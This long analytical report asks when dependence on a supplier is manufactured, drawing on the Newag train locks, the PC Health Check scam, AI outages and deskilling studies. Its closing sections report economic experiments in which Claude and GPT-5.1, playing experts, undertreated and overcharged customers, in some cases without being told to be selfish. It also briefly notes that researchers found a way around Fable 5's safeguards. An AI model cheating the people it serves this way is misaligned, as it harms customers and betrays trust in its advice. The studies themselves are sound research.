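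Newag's most recent defence is an audit that it commissioned. In May 2026 the company told the Polish news agency PAP that an expert from a research institution had examined the Impuls software and had not confirmed the mechanisms, according to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*. The audit's value depends on which copy of the software the expert saw, because a clean copy from Newag's archive would not show what was running on the trains in 2022.

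Woźniak says that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, judged the analysts' conclusions trustworthy and passed the matter to the authorities. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate* adds that Janusz Cieszyński, a former digital affairs minister, confirmed the findings. This support matters because SPS was paying the analysts and stood to gain from their conclusions. It is much stronger evidence that the locks existed than of who put them there.

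### The lawsuits and inquiries

Newag has sued Dragon Sector's members and SPS in Warsaw and Gdańsk. In Warsaw, it is claiming more than 6.4 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła*, from March 2026. In Gdańsk, it is claiming more than 5.1 million, mainly for damage to its reputation. At the first hearing of the copyright case, in August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public.

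The copyright dispute is about whether the analysts were allowed to decompile the software, or turn it back into code a person can read. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful purchaser may do this to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag says nobody involved was a lawful purchaser, because the railway had no licence. It also says the analysts corrected no error, since they only changed a stored value, and so had no need to decompile anything.

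This last point has some merit, because the analysts found the values largely by comparing memory and did most of their code reading after the first train was running. But they could not have found the calendar rule by comparing memory. Even once a train is running again, the railway needs to know what stopped it to avoid the same trouble next year.

Official bodies have moved slowly. Newag says that the competition office, UOKiK, declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the complaint a civil matter. UOKiK has since opened preliminary proceedings into the company's market practices, according to Spider's Web. By December 2024, Redford and colleagues had counted six official investigations, two of them criminal. CBA's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* announces one inquiry, an audit by Poland's anti-corruption bureau. Since March 2024 the bureau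 has been examining a contract for 17 Newag trains in West Pomerania, including technical solutions that Newag may have used.

In May 2026 the criminal investigation was still open and no Newag employee faced charges, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak*. Newag had also sued Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who had raised the affair in committee. wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!* reports that a court in Tarnów had rejected the civil suit because of her parliamentary immunity. The company had asked parliament to lift the immunity.

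Newag accepts that the trains stopped and that SPS and the analysts got them running again. The analysts, whom a competitor had hired, reported finding locks. CERT Polska believes this finding, but Newag disputes it. The claim that Newag wrote the locks to win maintenance work is an allegation. In May 2026 the lawsuits were still under way, and prosecutors had not accused anyone of writing the locks.

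### Testing the trains

If the analysts are right, the result of the counterfactual test depends on which need we count. The trains needed an overhaul after a million kilometres whatever the software did, so that need isn't manufactured. The need to have somebody unlock a train is entirely manufactured, because the same train without the lock wouldn't have it. The locks also changed who could do the overhaul. If trains won't run after any competitor has worked on them, the railway has to use Newag and pay its price, which was about 14% higher in the 2021 bids. An investigator who only counted overhauls would miss this effect, because the number is the same with and without the locks.

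The railway came close to running the disclosure test on itself. It was about to drop SPS and hand its trains to Newag, but kept SPS once its representatives saw a train that could run. It relied on Newag less than it had seemed to, and partly because it believed nobody else could start the trains. Newag's licence argument is also relevant to the test. If the railway had known from the start that it needed a software licence, it might well have bought one, and would then have depended on Newag as people ordinarily depend on the owner of a patent or copyright. It could at least have included the licence price when comparing trains.

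The origin test gives the clearest answer. Somebody looked up the coordinates of a competitor's yard and typed them in, since neither selection nor an innocent by-product could plausibly have produced its outline. Even the faulty calendar rule is evidence of intent, because it was a failed attempt to target one particular date. The code is therefore strong evidence of what its author wanted, though it doesn't identify the author.

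### The PC Health Check scan

From at least 2009 until late 2016, the American office supply chains Office Depot and OfficeMax, which merged in 2013, offered customers free computer check-ups. Staff installed a program called PC Health Check and ran it in front of the customer. Its developer, Support.com, also did any repairs remotely, and the companies shared the proceeds.

The opening screen asked about four problems: frequent pop-ups, slowness, virus warnings and crashes. The program then appeared to scan for malware. According to the FTC, ticking the box for any one of these problems produced a report of malware symptoms or infections, whatever the scan found. In its complaint, the FTC (2019) says the program "by design, could not" have found anything that led to these results. A button then took the customer to a list of recommended services, which could cost hundreds of dollars.

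The alleged deception was to present a customer's own answer as something a scan had found. Asking about symptoms is a reasonable way to begin, as it is for a doctor, and malware does cause pop-ups and crashes. The program would have been accurate if it had listed malware as one possible cause of the trouble customers described.

In 2012 an OfficeMax worker told managers that the software reported malware symptoms on healthy computers just because someone had ticked a box. The worker refused to lie to customers "for our store to make a few extra dollars". The FTC says that complaints kept coming and that Office Depot told its stores to carry on and aim to turn at least half of all check-ups into sales. The company paid extra commission to managers and staff who met their weekly goals and criticized those who did not.

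In late 2016 a Seattle television station reported that Office Depot stores were claiming to find malware symptoms on brand-new computers, and the company suspended the program. In March 2019 Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million and Support.com $10 million. The FTC later sent 541,247 refund cheques averaging $63.35, a little over $34 million in all.

These facts come only from the FTC, which brings a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that somebody is breaking the law. The companies settled at once without admitting anything, so no court weighed the evidence. But the main allegation is about how the software worked, and the companies could have disproved it by showing a run in which the scan changed the result.

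### Testing the scan

To measure the manufactured share, the investigator has to count repairs sold, as with the factory's false fault reports. Counting infections would put the share at zero, because PC Health Check did not infect anybody's computer. Suppose 100 customers bought a malware repair and an honest scan would have found malware on 30 of their computers. If those 30 customers would have bought the repair anyway, the manufactured share is 70%.

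Nobody has published how many of the buyers actually had malware. The refunds do not show this, because a customer who received a cheque may still have had malware. Comparing buyers with other computer owners would not help either, because people whose computers crash and fill with pop-ups are more likely than most to have malware.

The trains are the opposite case. The alleged locks created a real problem, which anyone could have seen by counting the trains unable to leave the workshop. But the investigator has to count the right fault. The train with the calendar rule was stuck and reported a broken compressor, but its compressor was fine, so a count of broken compressors would have missed it.

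On the FTC's account, people with clean computers would not have bought malware repairs if they had known that the tick had produced the warning, because they would have had no more reason to pay than before they entered the shop. The owner of a slow computer might still have paid someone to speed it up, but that is a different and probably cheaper service. The employees are useful witnesses because they knew how the program worked, and at least one of them thought that using its results to sell repairs was lying.

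Someone had to write the rule connecting the boxes to the report. It could have begun as a crude questionnaire that the sales staff later oversold. Even so, the companies had heard by 2012 what it was doing, according to the FTC, and they kept it for four more years while paying staff for the sales it produced. The sales target is also suspicious because, although retailers set targets for everything, offering commission cannot raise the number of customers who have malware to remove.

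### Who could have found out

A passenger on a Polish platform could have learned only that the train was late, but the railways knew more. An executive of Koleje Mazowieckie, another operator, told a parliamentary meeting that his company ran 23 types of vehicle and had this trouble only with these trains. Operators who pooled their records could also have noticed that trains tended to fail after visits to independent workshops. That pattern justifies suspicion, but it equally fits Newag's claim that those workshops did not know what they were doing.

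Comparing the code could tell the two explanations apart, but an ordinary customer could not have done it. It took specialists, spare computers, memory from trains of both kinds, months of work and a debugging interface that happened to be open. It also exposed the analysts to claims of more than 11 million złoty. The comparison was possible only because somebody had written the conditions as explicit rules. A trained language model has no line of code listing the situations in which it will mislead a user, so the same method would reveal much less.

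Exposing PC Health Check took no such skill. A customer could have asked the shop to run it twice, once with a box ticked and once with none, and compared the reports. The television station brought in new computers, which was nearly as simple, but a new computer might not be clean, so running the program twice on one machine would have been stronger evidence. Customers had no reason to try either test. Malware removal is a credence good for most people, because a computer that was always clean looks the same afterwards as one that has been cleaned.

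This may be why the PC Health Check scan, the cruder scheme, lasted longer. SPS was losing thousands of dollars a day on several trains that would not move, and within months it had hired someone to find the cause. The customers whom the scan allegedly deceived went home with working computers, so it could run for at least seven years, four of them after employees had explained to managers how it worked.

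## Ordinary dependence on AI: lost access and lost skill

If the allegations are true, the Polish railway and Office Depot's customers had somebody to blame, but most people who struggle without a machine don't. They started using it because it worked, then arranged their lives around it.

Ordinary dependence on AI is easiest to see when access suddenly ends. It is harder to judge when the AI keeps running and its users slowly lose the ability to work without it. The AI has then caused a new need for help, even if nobody did anything wrong.

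### Four days without language models

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten people in South Korea to go without language models for four consecutive working days. Six were university students. The others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. The researchers chose frequent users who depended on the models for practical tasks, and did not study emotional attachment to chatbots. Participants wrote in an online diary when they felt the urge to use a model, and gave an interview of about an hour afterwards.

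Participants still got much of their work done, but more slowly or to a lower standard. They went back to Google and found it tiresome to think up search terms. They were reluctant to ask other people for help because they feared being a burden, although some who did found people more helpful than the model. The English teacher took so much longer to find materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her emails to her professor decided her English didn't have to be perfect.

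The same graduate student put other tasks off until the study was over, and an undergraduate stopped organising information. The undergraduate also said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. She had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. She was dependent on ChatGPT for coding, whereas the graduate student merely relied on it for emails.

Her remark also suggests that the study understates dependence. People with a deadline they couldn't meet without a model could choose not to volunteer, and almost any task can wait four days. The diaries can't show how often participants wanted a model, because the 200 entries exactly match the required minimum of five a day from each of ten people over four days.

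However, the researchers had chosen heavy users, and everyone around them could still use the models. One participant said that people who don't use the models are the only ones losing out. Someone who abstains alone falls behind colleagues, but if a whole office lost access, its deadlines might be extended.

Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people have reorganised their work around the models, not that they have lost skill. Their participants were less sure, since all ten said that using the models had held back their learning. They also reported that they understood their work better without a model and felt it was more their own. But even after working without one, the graduate student chose to stay dependent, concluding that as a researcher she had no reason to learn to code without help.

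### When Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models kept running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

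Developers who had been trying out Fable went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*. GPT-5.5 was cheaper but less capable. It cost $5 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and $30 per million output tokens, against $10 and $50 for Fable. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Fable scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 58.6%. The gap was much smaller on a test of command-line work, where Fable scored about 88% and GPT-5.5 82.7%.

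Nobody has published figures on how many customers switched to which model, or how much work they lost. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the ban had taken the best models from defenders. Their appeal shows that they valued the models, but not that they could not work without them.

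Fable's users are unlikely to have come to depend on it in three days. Most went back to what they had used the week before, so the 22-point gap on SWE-Bench Pro measures a gain they had only just received. The same ban two years later could have done much more damage, because by then companies might have hired fewer programmers and accepted work that only Fable could finish on time.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The model came back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The older Opus 4.8 answers those requests for Fable's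 users instead.

Access was also limited at first. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, after which Anthropic planned to charge for it by use. Anthropic later extended the offer to 19 July, then included Fable in its Max and Team Premium plans from 20 July. Subscribers on cheaper plans had to buy credits. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argues that competition, mainly from OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, had made the original plan unworkable. Gizmodo reported that some businesses were choosing cheaper models anyway.

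If Willison is right, customers were not trapped, since a supplier whose customers cannot leave has little reason to improve its offer. Competition would then have led to the improvement, as Hayek expected. Anthropic also did not manufacture the shortage, since the government ordered the restriction and Anthropic objected to it. The ban extended to Americans because Anthropic could not check nationality, but the company gained no sales from that.

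### Doctors who worked with a detector

Losing access to AI does less harm if people can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy. The doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, while detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The same doctors then did examinations with the software on some days and without it on others. They compared the unaided examinations with examinations from the three months before the software was introduced.

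Before they had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without it (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using a detector.

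The main objection is that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of everything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed appointments for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

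The patients changed too. More of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered the detection rate. Age was the strongest predictor of finding an adenoma, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 and over.

The fall was also very uneven. The centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points. Some of that may be regression to the mean, where an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. If the software dulls everyone's attention, it is hard to see why the rate would fall so much more among the women.

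Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, compared with 28.4% before they had it. In randomised trials, such software had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so it should have more than made up for a 6-point loss of skill. Either the software helped much less in these centres, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

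Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not settle them. They were replying to letters from doctors, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

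### A trial that found no loss

The results of a newer trial conflict with this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had a detector, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they don't require a laboratory.

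The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before the detector was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The detector helped the less experienced group while it was on, and once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, the group's rate afterwards was about the same as before.

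Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using the software. If so, a hospital could drop the software without lasting harm, and a supplier would have little power over the hospital.

But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a detection rate as low as about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The beginners gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline in unaided detection over three years, but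 doctors' improvement with time could have hidden a loss there too.

### Programmers who learned with an assistant

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this using random assignment, which the Polish study lacked. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who knew Python but had not used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code). Everyone had to complete two short tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the code for them.

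All the participants then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The assistant saved its users about two minutes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants who handed the whole task to the assistant tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations or asked about the underlying concepts did much better. How they used the assistant may not have caused the difference, since they chose how to use it and the more curious ones may have both asked more and learned more.

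The quiz came right after tasks that took about half an hour, so it cannot show what happens to a programmer over a year. It is still good evidence that people can finish a job with AI and learn less from it than if they had done it themselves. They may then need the assistant for the next job too.

### Why the counterfactual test condemns too much

Suppose a doctor has used adenoma-detection software for a year and can no longer match her old detection rate without it. Her patients needed someone to find their adenomas before the software existed, but she needs help finding them only because she has used it. Measured against a baseline of no software, the manufactured share of her need is 100%.

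Hardly anyone would say that the makers of pocket calculators run a racket. But by the same calculation we would have to condemn the calculator, because many adults who have forgotten long division would remember it if they still had to use it. We would also have to condemn satellite navigation, since drivers who follow a voice get less practice at reading maps.

The calculation goes wrong because skills fade when people stop practising them, whatever the reason. The doctor would also get rusty if a sharp-eyed nurse pointed out every growth to her. If a test counts this loss of skill against the helper, almost anything that does a job well enough for people to stop doing it themselves will fail. The most effective tools will fare worst, because people trust them enough to stop practising.

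Comparing the product with an honest version of it solves part of the problem. If an honest detector would have weakened the doctor's own detection skill just as much, none of the dependence is manufactured. But an honest detector might come with a warning about lost skill or a schedule for practising without it. Choosing which honest version to use as the baseline requires the disclosure and origin tests.

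Calculators pass both tests. Buyers know that pencil and paper still exist, and can guess that their arithmetic will get worse. Makers include a division key because people want to divide, so forgetting long division is a by-product. The detector also seems to pass. It marks growths because this helps doctors find them, and there is no sign in the Polish study that Olympus, the detector's maker, hid anything.

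van de Sande and colleagues make the comparison with calculators themselves. They call what happened in Poland "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and give their attention to other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. They recommend regular sessions without AI, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

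The comparison is limited because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong and anyone can buy another for a few pounds, whereas a detector misses some growths and the doctor is supposed to notice when it does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies rely on people to check the agents' work, but long use of automation erodes the skills they need to do so.

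That makes the loss of skill more dangerous than forgetting long division, but no more manufactured. A hospital might have good reason to refuse a detector even if its maker had designed and sold it honestly.

### What would change the verdict

Dependence on AI can be ordinary even when the supplier knows that users lose skill. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which published his and Shen's results and went on selling AI for programming. The company presumably earns more if programmers cannot go back to working without AI. But customers can read the findings and decide whether to have their junior staff write some code by hand.

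Dependence is partly manufactured when a supplier hides a loss of skill that its customers could have reduced. Suppose the maker of a detector had run its own study, found a 6-point fall in unaided detection, and sold the product without disclosing it. Hospitals that knew might have scheduled the sessions without AI that van de Sande and colleagues recommend. If those sessions would have limited the fall to 2 points, the supplier's silence accounts for the other 4, so two thirds of the lost skill is manufactured. The remaining third is ordinary dependence, because it would have occurred even if the supplier had disclosed the fall.

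A supplier that doesn't disclose the loss of skill could also make its product look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials compare doctors using AI with doctors not using it, and the second group may already have lost skill through using AI on other days. In their own data, the software seems to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but detection with the software is 3.1 points lower than in the months before it arrived. Both differences are small enough to be chance. But if the loss of skill is real, the first comparison treats making up for a loss the software caused as a benefit of the software.

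Budzyń and colleagues knew of no earlier study of the effect in colonoscopy, so a manufacturer in 2021 had no result to disclose. It did have a warning, because the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had raised the risk in 2019. A company that read the warning and deliberately avoided checking would be closer to the negligent salvor than to the maker of calculators.

The hardest case is when a supplier drops a design that preserved users' skills. For example, a coding assistant might ask programmers to predict what a piece of code will do before it explains the code. If they learn more but use of the assistant falls by a tenth, the company might remove the feature. That would look bad, but use could have fallen either because programmers found the questions irritating and moved to a rival or because they had learned enough to need less help.

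The company's figures for total use would look the same either way, so an investigator would have to find out what the missing users did next. If they switched to another assistant, the company was responding to what its customers wanted. If they wrote more code on their own, the company removed the feature because the feature worked. That would be intent if a manager knew this, and selection if an automated experiment kept whichever version got the most use.

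It would also help to know whether the company kept the questions as an option. Irritation is a reason to turn them off by default, but not to take them away from programmers who want to learn.

Whether a supplier gains from a user's lost skill also depends on how it charges. A company that charges by use earns more whenever a programmer asks for help with something she used to know. A company that charges a flat subscription may lose money on her extra questions, because it pays for the computing power to answer them. It gains from her lost skill only if that keeps her from cancelling, so the investigator should look at cancellations as well as use.

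## Language models as experts who both diagnose and sell

A programmer who has forgotten how to debug still knows what she wants from her AI assistant, but a small business owner who asks a chatbot whether she needs an accountant is relying on it to determine what she needs. If the chatbot's operator earns a commission from accountants, the operator profits when the chatbot advises her to hire one.

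Such advice is a credence good, like the malware repairs sold after a PC Health Check scan. A shopper can judge a shirt before buying it and a restaurant after eating there, but a driver whose car runs well with a new gearbox cannot tell whether a new seal would have been enough.

### How much demand doctors create

Economists have debated for fifty years whether doctors create demand for their own work. In *Supplier-Induced Demand*, Evans (1974) argued that doctors know so much more than their patients that they can influence how much care patients want without changing the price. Remco Mocking explains in a master's thesis that the doctors in Evans's model like income but dislike pushing care on people, so they do it only when the extra income outweighs that dislike.

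The early evidence came from studies comparing the number of doctors with the use of medical care. According to *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care*, the economists Victor Fuchs and Marcia Kramer found in 1972 that the number of doctors per person better explained how often Americans saw a doctor than income, price or insurance did. Fuchs reported in 1978 that more surgeons meant more operations, and took this as support for what he called the "demand-shifting hypothesis".

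These figures have innocent explanations too. Surgeons may settle where many people need operations, and a patient who no longer has to wait three months may go ahead with an operation she would otherwise have skipped. In Norway, contract doctors earned less where there were more doctors, so they evidently could not create enough work to make up for the competition.

Changes in how doctors are paid give better evidence, because the incentive changes while the patients stay much the same. The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement* quotes a Dutch study of doctors who began to receive a fee for each service to patients with social insurance. Care that doctors initiated rose more for those patients than for others. How much demand doctors induce is still disputed, but the post endorses the economist Thomas McGuire's conclusion that they induce some, in line with their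 financial interests.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as induced demand. The encyclopedia entry *Physician-Induced Demand* adopts McGuire's definition, in which a doctor induces demand by influencing a patient against the doctor's own view of the patient's best interests. A broader definition covers any care that patients would have refused if they had known what the doctor knew. A surgeon who sincerely believes in a useless operation induces demand only under the broader definition.

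The broader definition is close to the disclosure test, while McGuire's depends on the doctor's state of mind. McGuire's definition is hard to apply to a language model because there is no agreed way to establish what a model takes the user's best interests to be.

### Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging

An expert can cheat a customer in three ways. Overtreatment is selling a bigger remedy than necessary, such as a new engine for a car with a loose wire. Undertreatment is selling a remedy too small to work, such as new wiring for a car with a ruined engine. Overcharging is billing for a bigger remedy than the one provided, such as billing for a new engine after fixing a loose wire.

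Only overtreatment manufactures a need by itself. The overcharged driver needed the wire fixed and got it fixed, but paid too much. The undertreated driver needed a new engine and still needs one. The overtreated driver bought an engine because the mechanic persuaded her she had a problem she didn't have.

Undertreatment can still bring the expert extra work if the customer comes back. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which a customer with an unsolved problem can return to the same expert or go to the trouble of finding another. A dishonest expert can sell a cheap repair that is bound to fail, then sell the expensive one when the customer returns. If the repairs cost £300 and £700, the customer spends £1,000. An honest expert would have sold her only the £700 repair, which she needed from the start, so 30% of her spending went on a repair she didn't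 need.

Xu and colleagues also find that customers can end up worse off when more of the experts are honest. Customers then accept recommendations more readily, which gives the remaining dishonest experts more reason to cheat. A chatbot that gives good advice on almost everything could earn similar trust, which its operator could exploit on the few questions where there is money to be made.

### The prices that make honesty pay

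*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard economic model of these markets. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has either a big problem or a small one, both equally likely, and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to her, and she gets 1.6 if she stays out of the market.

The big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. The small treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only a small problem. Each expert posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. The customer chooses an expert based on these prices and must then accept whatever treatment the expert gives her. Experts can diagnose every problem perfectly at no cost.

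With no rules, an expert earns most by giving every customer the small treatment and charging for the big one. Customers expect this, so they look only at the price of the big treatment, P. Half of them will have a problem that the small treatment doesn't solve, so a customer's expected payoff is

0.5 × (10 − P) + 0.5 × (0 − P) = 5 − P

She will come only if this is at least 1.6, so P can be at most 3.4, or 3 if prices are whole numbers. At that price she earns 2 on average and the expert earns 3 − 2 = 1. No expert gains by charging less, because a price of 2 would only cover the cost.

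Now suppose that customers can verify which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the price for that treatment. The expert will prefer whichever treatment has the larger markup (price minus cost). At prices of 3 and 8, the markup is 1 on the small treatment and 2 on the big one, so everybody gets the big one. Of every 100 customers, about 50 would have been fine with the small treatment, so half the demand for big treatments is manufactured.

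At prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 either way and has no motive to overtreat. The model assumes that experts are honest when cheating gains them nothing. A customer who expects honest treatment at these prices can look forward to

10 − (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7) = 5

An expert who planned to give everyone the big treatment would have to charge 7 to earn the same profit of 1, and would leave the customer with only 3. One who planned to give everyone the small treatment could charge 3 and leave the customer with 2 on average. Experts with equal markups should therefore win all the business, as long as customers compare markups.

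Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem but can bill for either treatment. Experts then always charge the higher price, and their average cost is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Competition brings the price down to 5, so the expert again earns 1 and the customer gets 10 − 5 = 5. Customers with small problems pay for a treatment they didn't get, but experts solve everyone's problem.

Overtreatment is profitable only when customers can verify which treatment they received and some treatments carry a higher markup than others. An expert who can bill for the larger treatment without providing it has no reason to provide one that costs 6 when one that costs 2 would be enough. But an unnecessary software subscription costs the seller almost nothing to supply, so the seller has little reason to bill for it without delivering it. The customer can then verify that she received the subscription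 without learning whether she needed it.

Many AI companies would also find it difficult to arrange equal markups. If an assistant can either answer a question for free or refer the user to a partner who pays a commission, the company earns more from the referral. To remove the motive to refer, the company would have to earn the same either way, for example by charging users a flat fee and refusing commissions.

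### Claude as the expert

Erlei first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, play both the experts and the customers in 480 simulated markets, 40 for each combination of three sets of rules and four instructions about the expert's goal. Every customer visited an expert under liability, and none did without it. The experts' prices were too high for a customer who expected them to cheat.

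Human experts, recruited online and playing for real money, were more honest than the theory predicts. Between 15% and 20% of them overcharged, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one customer. With no rules, 66% of human customers took the risk of visiting a human expert.

Erlei then had other people act as customers of experts played by Claude, which was told to maximise the payoff of the person it represented. With no rules, Claude always gave the small treatment and charged for the big one. Between 44% and 50% of customers visited Claude, depending on the example data it had seen.

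Customers who stayed away from Claude were right to do so. A group of four customers earned at most 3.6 in total with Claude, compared with 7.4 with human experts and 6.4 if they had all stayed away. The experts' total rose from 3.2 with humans to between 5.2 and 10 with Claude. Liability removed the difference in trust between human experts and Claude, with 77% or 78% of customers visiting either kind. But Claude was instructed to be selfish and the human experts were not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using Claude from the effect of the instructions.

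In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal. Some of the 610 customers could see which goal each expert had chosen, and others could not. With no rules, 53% of customers who could not see the goal chose an expert whose Claude maximised the expert's own payoff, compared with 11% of those who could. The share choosing an expert whose Claude maximised the joint payoff of expert and customer was 20% when the goal was hidden and 58% when it was visible.

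This works as a disclosure test, and most of the reliance on selfish experts disappeared once customers were told the experts' goal. Those experts had attracted customers with low prices of 3 and 5. By the formula above, a customer who pays 5 to an expert who always cheats can expect 5 − 5 = 0. The result depends on customers being able to believe the stated goal. Erlei guaranteed this, but a company can publish a goal for its assistant and train or instruct it to do something else.

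### GPT-5.1 as the expert

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) reran the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every role. Of the markets they simulated, 600 lasted one round and 240 lasted sixteen, which let agents learn from experience. In the single-round markets with no rules, customers visited only experts who aimed to maximise the joint payoff, and these experts charged so little that they lost money. Under liability, every customer again entered the market.

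In the longer markets, prices fell and most customers took part, but many experts kept cheating. The table shows the range of fraud rates across these markets, which had either no rules or verifiable treatment. Overcharging is possible only in those with no rules. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment with nearly the same set-up.

| Expert | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
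|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 36–73% | 8–19% | 62–79% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 87–100% | 0% | 62–100% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 97–100% | 0% | 95–99% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 0–5% | 25–39% | 4–21% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise joint payoff | 3–13% | 7–32% | 7% |

One sentence in the prompt therefore changed GPT-5.1 from an expert that nearly always undertreated into one that rarely did. The row with no stated goal is more worrying because the model cheated without being told to be selfish. However, it was told to play a participant in an experiment and find a strategy, which may have suggested that the point was to win.

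Letting customers recognise individual experts from round to round raised customers' total earnings over sixteen rounds from 103 to 184 in markets with no rules and no stated goal. When experts were maximising their own payoff, it lowered customers' earnings from 160 to 55, about half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market. Customers kept returning to experts who had cheated them as long as the price was low.

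Verifiable treatment helped much less than the theory predicts, for a similar reason. When experts had no stated goal and customers could not recognise individual experts, the small treatment sold for about 2.7 on average and the big one was priced at about 5.5. An expert made 0.7 on the small treatment and lost 0.5 on the big one, so anyone comparing markups would have expected to get the small one. Customers still went to the experts, and none of the big problems were solved.

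The fair-minded experts overtreated the most. In the markets with verifiable treatment where customers could not recognise them, they gave the big treatment to 39% of customers with small problems. Average prices were about 4.2 for the small treatment and 6.4 for the big one. The small treatment would have left the customer with 5.8 and the expert with 2.2, a gap of 3.6. The big one left them with 3.6 and 0.4, so both were poorer but the gap was slightly smaller, at 3.2.

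That cannot be the whole explanation. When there were no rules and customers had no way to recognise experts, prices averaged about 4 and 5, so overtreating widened the gap, but experts still did it 26% of the time. In both cases, experts earned less from the unnecessary treatment than they would have from the small one. The customer bought something she didn't need, but no one manufactured that need in order to profit.

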